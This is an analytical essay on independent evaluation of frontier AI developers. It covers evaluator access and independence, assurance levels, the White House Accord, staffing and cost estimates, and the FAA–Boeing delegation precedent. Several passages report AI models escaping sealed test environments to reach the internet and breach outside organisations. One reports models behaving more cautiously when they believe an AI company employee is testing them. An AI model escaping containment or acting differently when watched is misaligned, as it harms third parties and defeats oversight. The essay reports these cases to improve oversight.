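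| Condition | November terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control their own reports and have no other significant business with AI companies | Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions; Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Four, each with its own subject |
| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for a limited time and for stated reasons | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected them; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
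| Companies cannot retaliate, and funding survives an unwelcome finding | Transluce takes no fee that OpenAI could withhold, but needs its consent for the broader 2027 assessment |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff | Not met |

The missing access weakens the rest, because even an evaluator with full control of its report can only describe what it was able to see. Using four organisations doesn't help much if the company chose what to show each of them.

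The Forum has also published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, which will let readers compare engagements whose terms developers used to keep confidential. AEF-1 is not a form of accreditation, and the Forum cannot stop a developer from hiring an evaluator that ignores it. The open letter calls for minimum conditions for evaluations to be codified and enforced.

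### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic has offered wider access but raised a different problem of independence. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that the company gave six METR researchers this access in October. John Strand, a security specialist interviewed for the article, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell, another specialist, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff. He also warned that the six researchers would have as much to read as an employee does and would spend most of their time keeping up.

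Krell's objection is good, and it also applies to Apollo's six at OpenAI. But narrowing the access, as OpenAI has done, only lets the developer instead of the evaluators choose what goes unread, without giving the evaluators more capacity.

Accenture was Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, and its AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic have also been business partners since December 2025, with a group that they run together, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This relationship conflicts with the Forum's condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. It also resembles Arthur Andersen's position at Enron. Accenture is far larger than any specialist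 evaluator and could probably survive losing Anthropic's fee, but it also has the partnership to protect.

Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments.

The Forum's letter cites public support for embedded evaluators from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have gone furthest in turning that support into agreements, so evaluators have few examples to point to when pressing the other companies for better terms.

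### How much assurance the engagements give

The four grades of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AAL), offer a scale for judging these engagements:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems, largely on the company's word.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and a broader view of the company, so that it can check more of the company's statements for itself. Brundage and colleagues consider this the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
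- **AAL-3** requires enough access and independent checking to begin to rule out serious deception by the company.
- **AAL-4** would provide continuous verification that could withstand a determined attempt to deceive the auditor.

The Hugging Face inquiry fits AAL-1. It lasted six days on site, covered one incident and depended on records, credits and invitations from OpenAI. The work of Apollo, Transluce and METR under the November agreements also fits AAL-1, although direct access to training records and unreleased models is a feature of higher levels. OpenAI still chooses the models or the training run and decides whether to grant extra requests, so an evaluator could not tell whether the company had steered it away from the worst evidence.

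METR's engagement at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if the six researchers really can follow evidence wherever an employee could. Strictly, though, Brundage and colleagues' levels apply to audits of whole companies, and each of these engagements examines only part of one. Goodfire's work is hard to place on the scale because its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

Several narrow AAL-1 reviews do not add up to an AAL-2 audit. Even if Apollo found no sign of subversion in one stage of training, Transluce approved a selection of tests, and METR found the largest run well behaved, a problem in OpenAI's release decisions or in a model outside all three reviews would go unnoticed. An AAL-2 audit would need one organisation with the right to see everything and the duty to report on the whole.

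### The White House Accord

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the November assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump on 29 September. Besides the auditors, the accord covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

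A company that never hired an auditor would break its promise under the accord but no law. The accord is also unclear about what counts as compliance. An external auditor of safety controls would normally examine whether a company's procedures work across all its models. OpenAI's four assessors will each study a narrower question, and one is mainly helping the company's researchers. OpenAI can still count their work towards the accord, and no one who disagrees has the power to fine it.

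Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's much more demanding promise of employee-like access. A weak public commitment can make a stronger private one easier to abandon, because the company can still truthfully say it is keeping the public one. Illinois law, by contrast, obliges an auditor to report every departure from the state's requirements, whatever the developer has promised elsewhere.

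A voluntary accord may still have helped. OpenAI had little legal reason to admit outside evaluators in November, and political pressure after the summer's incidents evidently contributed to its decision. That pressure could fade after the next election or news cycle, and developers could then let the pilots expire without breaking any rule.

### When the tests themselves cause harm

Evaluators can also cause the damage they are trying to prevent if they fail to isolate a model from real systems during a hacking test. That isolation failed in several tests in 2026, including those in which Anthropic's models breached outside organisations. Tom's Guide reported that the models had reached the open internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed off.

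ITPro traced some of these failures, which involved models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, to misconfigurations at Irregular, a private AI security company that tests models. Several statements about the incidents mention Irregular, but a developer has an interest in blaming its contractor. A developer that lends out a capable model also shares responsibility for checking where it will run.

None of the accreditation schemes now in law or before Congress focuses on this danger. They assess whether an evaluator is competent, independent and honest, but such an evaluator could still leave a test machine connected to the internet. California comes closest, because its procedures for ending an IVO's designation must account for lapses in cybersecurity. An accrediting body could go further and require evaluators to prove before each test that the model cannot get out of the test environment,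 to have someone watching who can stop the model, and to report every escape to the authorities as well as to the client.

Such rules would be unusually easy to enforce because an inspector can check fairly quickly whether a machine can reach the outside world, but may struggle to judge whether an evaluator tried hard enough to get past a model's safeguards. This part of accreditation could start before anyone agrees on how to measure dangerous capabilities. Government institutes should meet the same requirements because they test models whose safeguards have been removed.

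If several developers use one testing firm, the same misconfiguration can affect all of them, and a regulator that suspended the firm would interrupt testing across the industry. An accrediting body could instead suspend only the firm's hacking tests until an inspector has checked its systems.

An organisation attacked by a stray model has no contract with the evaluator or the developer, and those two can blame each other. The simplest remedy would be to let the victim claim against the developer, which could then recover the money from the evaluator under their contract. Developers would then have a financial reason to inspect a test environment before providing a model to run in it. Evaluators would probably need insurance, which would burden the smallest non-profits most, so a public fund or a levy might have to help them.

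The FRONTIER Act's liability shield is also worth reconsidering, because the case for protecting small evaluators is weaker during a test, when the evaluator controls the environment and can prevent the harm. If Congress keeps the shield, the law should state that the shield does not cover damage from an evaluator's own tests.

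## How many evaluators the flagged models would need

Four outside teams each study part of OpenAI's work. If a law required reviews of that depth for every flagged model, evaluators would need far more people, and a regulator would need its own staff to supervise them. The available figures are rough but give a fair idea of the scale.

### How many models there are to review

The 33 models that Epoch AI places above 10^25 FLOP come from 12 developers, seven of them American and three Chinese. Only two exceed the American threshold of 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Today's totals must be higher, because the list ends in mid-2025 and leaves out models such as Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April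 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* starts from about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148 for the higher threshold.

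Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, computing prices and run lengths, then assumes that other models will be distributed below it as they have been since 2010. If recent trends continue, about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would mean about 120 at the start of 2029, within the other forecast's range but well above its median. The 2027 figure falls to 10 if investment stalls and rises to 80 if it booms.

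Epoch AI counts a model and any later versions trained on top of it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once. A regulator that treated R1 as a new model would have more models to evaluate than the forecast implies.

Staffing depends more on the number of new models each year than on the running total. The medians in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply an average of about 37 new models a year above 10^25 until the end of 2028, and about 21 above 10^26, with most of them in the later years. A threshold that rose with the largest training run would keep the number steadier, since the paper forecasts only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of that run. But it might no longer flag a model that could help someone build a weapon, just because a rival had trained a larger one.

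### From models to people

A simple formula turns reviews into staff, where a person-day is one person's work for one day:

staff needed = (reviews a year × person-days per review ÷ working days per person) × (1 + share of reviews repeated as backchecks)

Apollo Research's plan to put six people inside OpenAI for four months comes to about 500 person-days. OpenAI admitted four outside organisations in November. If 20 flagged models a year each needed four teams like Apollo's, the reviews would take 40,000 person-days, or about 180 people working full-time for 220 days a year. Repeating a fifth of the reviews, the share of readings that the engineering colleges rechecked in Gujarat, would raise the total to about 220 people.

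By a rough estimate, the illustration's 2,000 person-days per model is more work than the British institute has done on each model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. If 100 technical staff had done nothing else for two years, each model would have taken about 1,500 person-days. The true figure must be lower, because the institute was still growing and its staff also do research. CAISI's reviews have presumably been lighter still, since it completed more than 40 on a much smaller budget.

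Each row below changes one input and leaves the rest of the illustration as it was. The figures leave out backchecks.

| Change | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| Each team is five people for two weeks (50 person-days) | 18 |
| One team per model instead of four | 45 |
| 15 new models a year, as under a threshold that rises with the largest run | 135 |
| 37 new models a year, the average forecast above 10^25 | 335 |
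| Three updates a year, each needing a quarter of a full review | 320 |
| Two updates a year, each needing a full review | 545 |
| 200 working days a year instead of 220 | 200 |

The number of evaluators needed depends most on the depth of each review. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent at most 18 person-days at OpenAI's offices, whereas Apollo's plan takes about 500, so reviews already done or under way differ by a factor of almost 30. Forecasts of how many new models will cross the threshold differ by a factor of only about two and a half. What lawmakers require a review to include will therefore affect the number of evaluators more than how many models cross the threshold.

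Repeat reviews after updates multiply the staff needed, so 37 models a year with two full repeat reviews each would need about 1,000 people. Brundage and colleagues would avoid this by reviewing some things less often than others. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, in depth but only periodically, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the settings that change from day to day. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when any of them stopped being true.

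Evaluators could also stay with a company instead of starting again with every model. Keeping four six-person teams all year at each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list would take 288 people, or 120 at only five leading developers. But long stays could make the teams less critical. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that embedding was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

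These figures count only the days people spend on reviews, and leave out the time evaluators need to develop tests, train recruits and manage their organisations. If that work took half their time, every number in the table would double.

### What a review might cost

Salaries give a lower limit on the price. At the British institute's top rate of about $195,000 a year, 500 person-days cost about $440,000, and four teams cost nearly $1.8 million per model. That is about 2.5% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an AI audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would pay for about one team. A private firm would also have to cover offices, insurance, secure equipment and salaries closer to those at AI companies, so its bill could easily be several times higher. Non-profits such as METR and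 Transluce have not charged developers, so they offer little guide to the market price.

Computing could cost far more than staff. For each person-day on site, the credits that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators were worth roughly 25 times the salary cost at the British rate. The ratio would not hold for every review, because that inquiry used AI agents heavily and credits at list price overstate what the computing cost OpenAI, but a budget that covered only salaries would be far too low.

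### Who could do the work now

Few organisations specialise in testing advanced models, and most of them are new. Hurel and colleagues name four: Apollo Research, METR, Irregular and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing that Brundage leads. Transluce, SecureBio and Redwood Research also specialise in this work. Irregular raised $80 million from investors in 2025, and AVERI began in 2026 with about $7.5 million. In the illustration, four of the 20 reviews would occupy 16 teams the size of Apollo's for four months.

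Larger firms are entering the field too. Accenture works inside Anthropic, the big accounting firms audit online platforms in Europe, and an employee of UL Solutions, an American product-testing company, co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper.

Official statistics make the supply look much bigger. A 2024 UK government study, which *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) summarises, counted 524 firms that sell AI assurance, meaning services and software for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. They employed more than 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy, but only 84 specialised in AI assurance. The government expected the British market to exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. A private forecast quoted beside it predicts that the world market will grow from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. That forecast deserves little trust, because the market would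 have to double every year for seven years.

Most of those 12,500 people probably could not test a frontier model. AI assurance also includes people who check recruitment tools for bias or sell software that logs chatbot errors. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that good testers are scarce because the work requires deep knowledge of a field such as virology, judgement that nobody can reduce to written rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. Many people have one of these qualities, but few have all four. The paper also argues that 10,000 less expert evaluators cannot replace 100 very good ones, because the larger group would write mostly easy and medium questions, which the strongest models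 all answer. It calls the top group the "evaluative 1%". The 1% is more a label than a measurement, but if 1% of Britain's assurance workers qualified, that would be about 125 people, fewer than the illustration needs.

A review team also needs a mix of specialists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot audit work they do not understand. He also argues that a million documents are useless to auditors who cannot talk to the staff, which makes it harder to shorten a review by handing over more files.

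Compliance reviews need people with less rare skills. If ten auditors spent three months a year reviewing each of the 12 developers, the work would take about 35 full-time staff, and one large accounting firm could supply them after some training. The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, are mostly compliance reviews. The shortage is therefore a much bigger problem for capability tests, attacks on safeguards and judgements about whether a safety framework is good enough than for checks on whether a company followed its own procedures.

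### Whether a market adds people

Supporters of private review argue that companies can hire specialists faster than governments can, and pay them more. Stein and colleagues agree that a high volume of audits requires private help. But governments, private evaluators and AI companies recruit many of the same people, which weakens the argument. The British institute, for example, has hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Commission's AI Office. A private firm that hired from the institute or the AI Office would not increase the total number of specialists.

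How much a private market adds to review capacity depends on where its evaluators come from. An engineer who leaves an AI company's product team to test models adds to that capacity. One who leaves the safety team adds less, because the company then has fewer people looking for problems before outside review. The clearest gain comes from people outside AI, such as biologists or security researchers, who learn to test models. Private firms can probably attract AI company staff better than a government can, because an engineer may accept a pay cut to join a private evaluator but refuse a government salary. Independence rules delay some of the gain from these recruits, because a cooling-off period keeps them from reviewing a former employer.

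Evaluators don't spend all their time on independent review either. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body cited by Hurel and colleagues, outside assessors confirm that a developer's own tests were sound, test its claims by other methods, and add to its capacity to run its own assessments. The third is ordinary contract work, and Goodfire's engagement at OpenAI looks much like it. Specialists hired for such work are unavailable for second-stage review.

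The supply of evaluators is also narrower than it needs to be. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models may lose their access or receive legal threats, and that evaluators and the organisations that support them are concentrated in rich countries. The first leaders of the auditors' international association all came from the United States, Britain, the EU and Canada. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith and follow accepted practice, which could bring in capable people who now stay away. This protection would help most with public models, which anyone with an account can test.

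### What could enlarge the supply

Guaranteed demand is the usual way to create a profession. A firm will spend two years training a tester if it expects to sell that person's work afterwards, but voluntary pilots don't give it that confidence because developers can end them. An audit duty like the one in Illinois helps, and Brundage and colleagues would add demand without a general mandate. They suggest that governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that regulators could quickly decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks, so that companies know what cover they need. The danger is that an audit duty takes effect before there are enough auditors, as happened with medical devices in Europe.

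Training evaluation staff takes time, whoever pays for it. Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to concentrate on one or two fields. This should bring people in sooner, but a full review would then need more organisations.

Shared tests would probably help sooner, because they reduce the person-days each review takes, the input that matters most. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that test developers can make some tests "model neutral", so that evaluators can reuse them on later models. Governments could write tests themselves, write them with contractors or pay others to write them. Stein and colleagues suggest developing methods on open models, which evaluators can test without a company's permission, and then applying them to closed ones.

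Reuse has limits. If many evaluators hold the same questions, the questions are more likely to leak into training data. Drawing out a model's full abilities by hand often requires methods that suit only that model, so evaluators must start this expensive work again each time. Some tests also rely on classified information, but Thurnherr and colleagues caution against exaggerating that obstacle, since much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance. For example, an evaluator can learn a good deal by checking how well a model helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure.

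Access arrangements waste some of evaluators' time. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, found that developers restrict access because they fear theft or leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. They propose common tiers of access, with safeguards that match the danger of each, such as time limits and access only to what the test requires. Google, which supported the project, has an interest in safeguards, but standard terms would also spare a six-person evaluator from negotiating a new contract with every developer.

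Automated evaluation could save the most labour. Software already runs many tests and scores the answers, and agents can read far more transcripts than a human team. The savings depend on someone checking the agents, because the Hugging Face investigators found the agents' judgement much worse than their own. Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently for a tester. In August 2026, Krywko reports, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the person for an AI company employee. The effect was small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. Designing tests that a model can't recognise requires the same few experts.

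### Supervising the delegates: the FAA and Boeing

A regulator that relies on private evaluators still needs people who can tell when the evaluators are wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had too few such people before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing did this through an internal unit whose members it chose and paid. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff, or one for every 33 members. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do this work itself.

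Early in the process, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the MAX met safety rules. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile changed MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The new version could move part of the tail about four times as far as the original design allowed, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. MCAS contributed to the crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

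A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA's limited involvement had left it unable to assess MCAS independently. The panel recommended checking whether the supervising office had enough experienced engineers, and it found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its delegates. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt such pressure. Investigators for a US House committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the delegation system sound and recommended keeping it.

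A bigger office might not have caught the flaw. Some FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but the information did not reach the engineers who needed it. Still, an office of 45 could examine only a small part of what 1,500 people did, and it depended on Boeing to point out which parts were new or dangerous.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a penalty. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against delegates.

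AI evaluators from outside firms would not be the developer's employees, so they should feel less pressure than Boeing's delegates did. But they would be harder to supervise, because the FAA's engineers had detailed standards and decades of experience with similar aircraft, and an AI regulator would have neither.

At the FAA's ratio, five or six officials would supervise the 180 evaluators in the illustration. They could keep a register and read some reports, but not repeat any of the work. A regulator that repeated a fifth of the 80 team reviews would need about 36 people to do so. Reading each report and its evidence, at 20 person-days apiece, would take another seven, and licensing, standards and enforcement perhaps a dozen more. The total is about 55 officials, or one for every three or four evaluators.

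On these assumptions, delegation would cut the government staff needed from 180 to 55, which is still more than CAISI could afford. The 36 who repeat the reviews would need the same skills as the evaluators they check, so the regulator would have to recruit them from the same small group.
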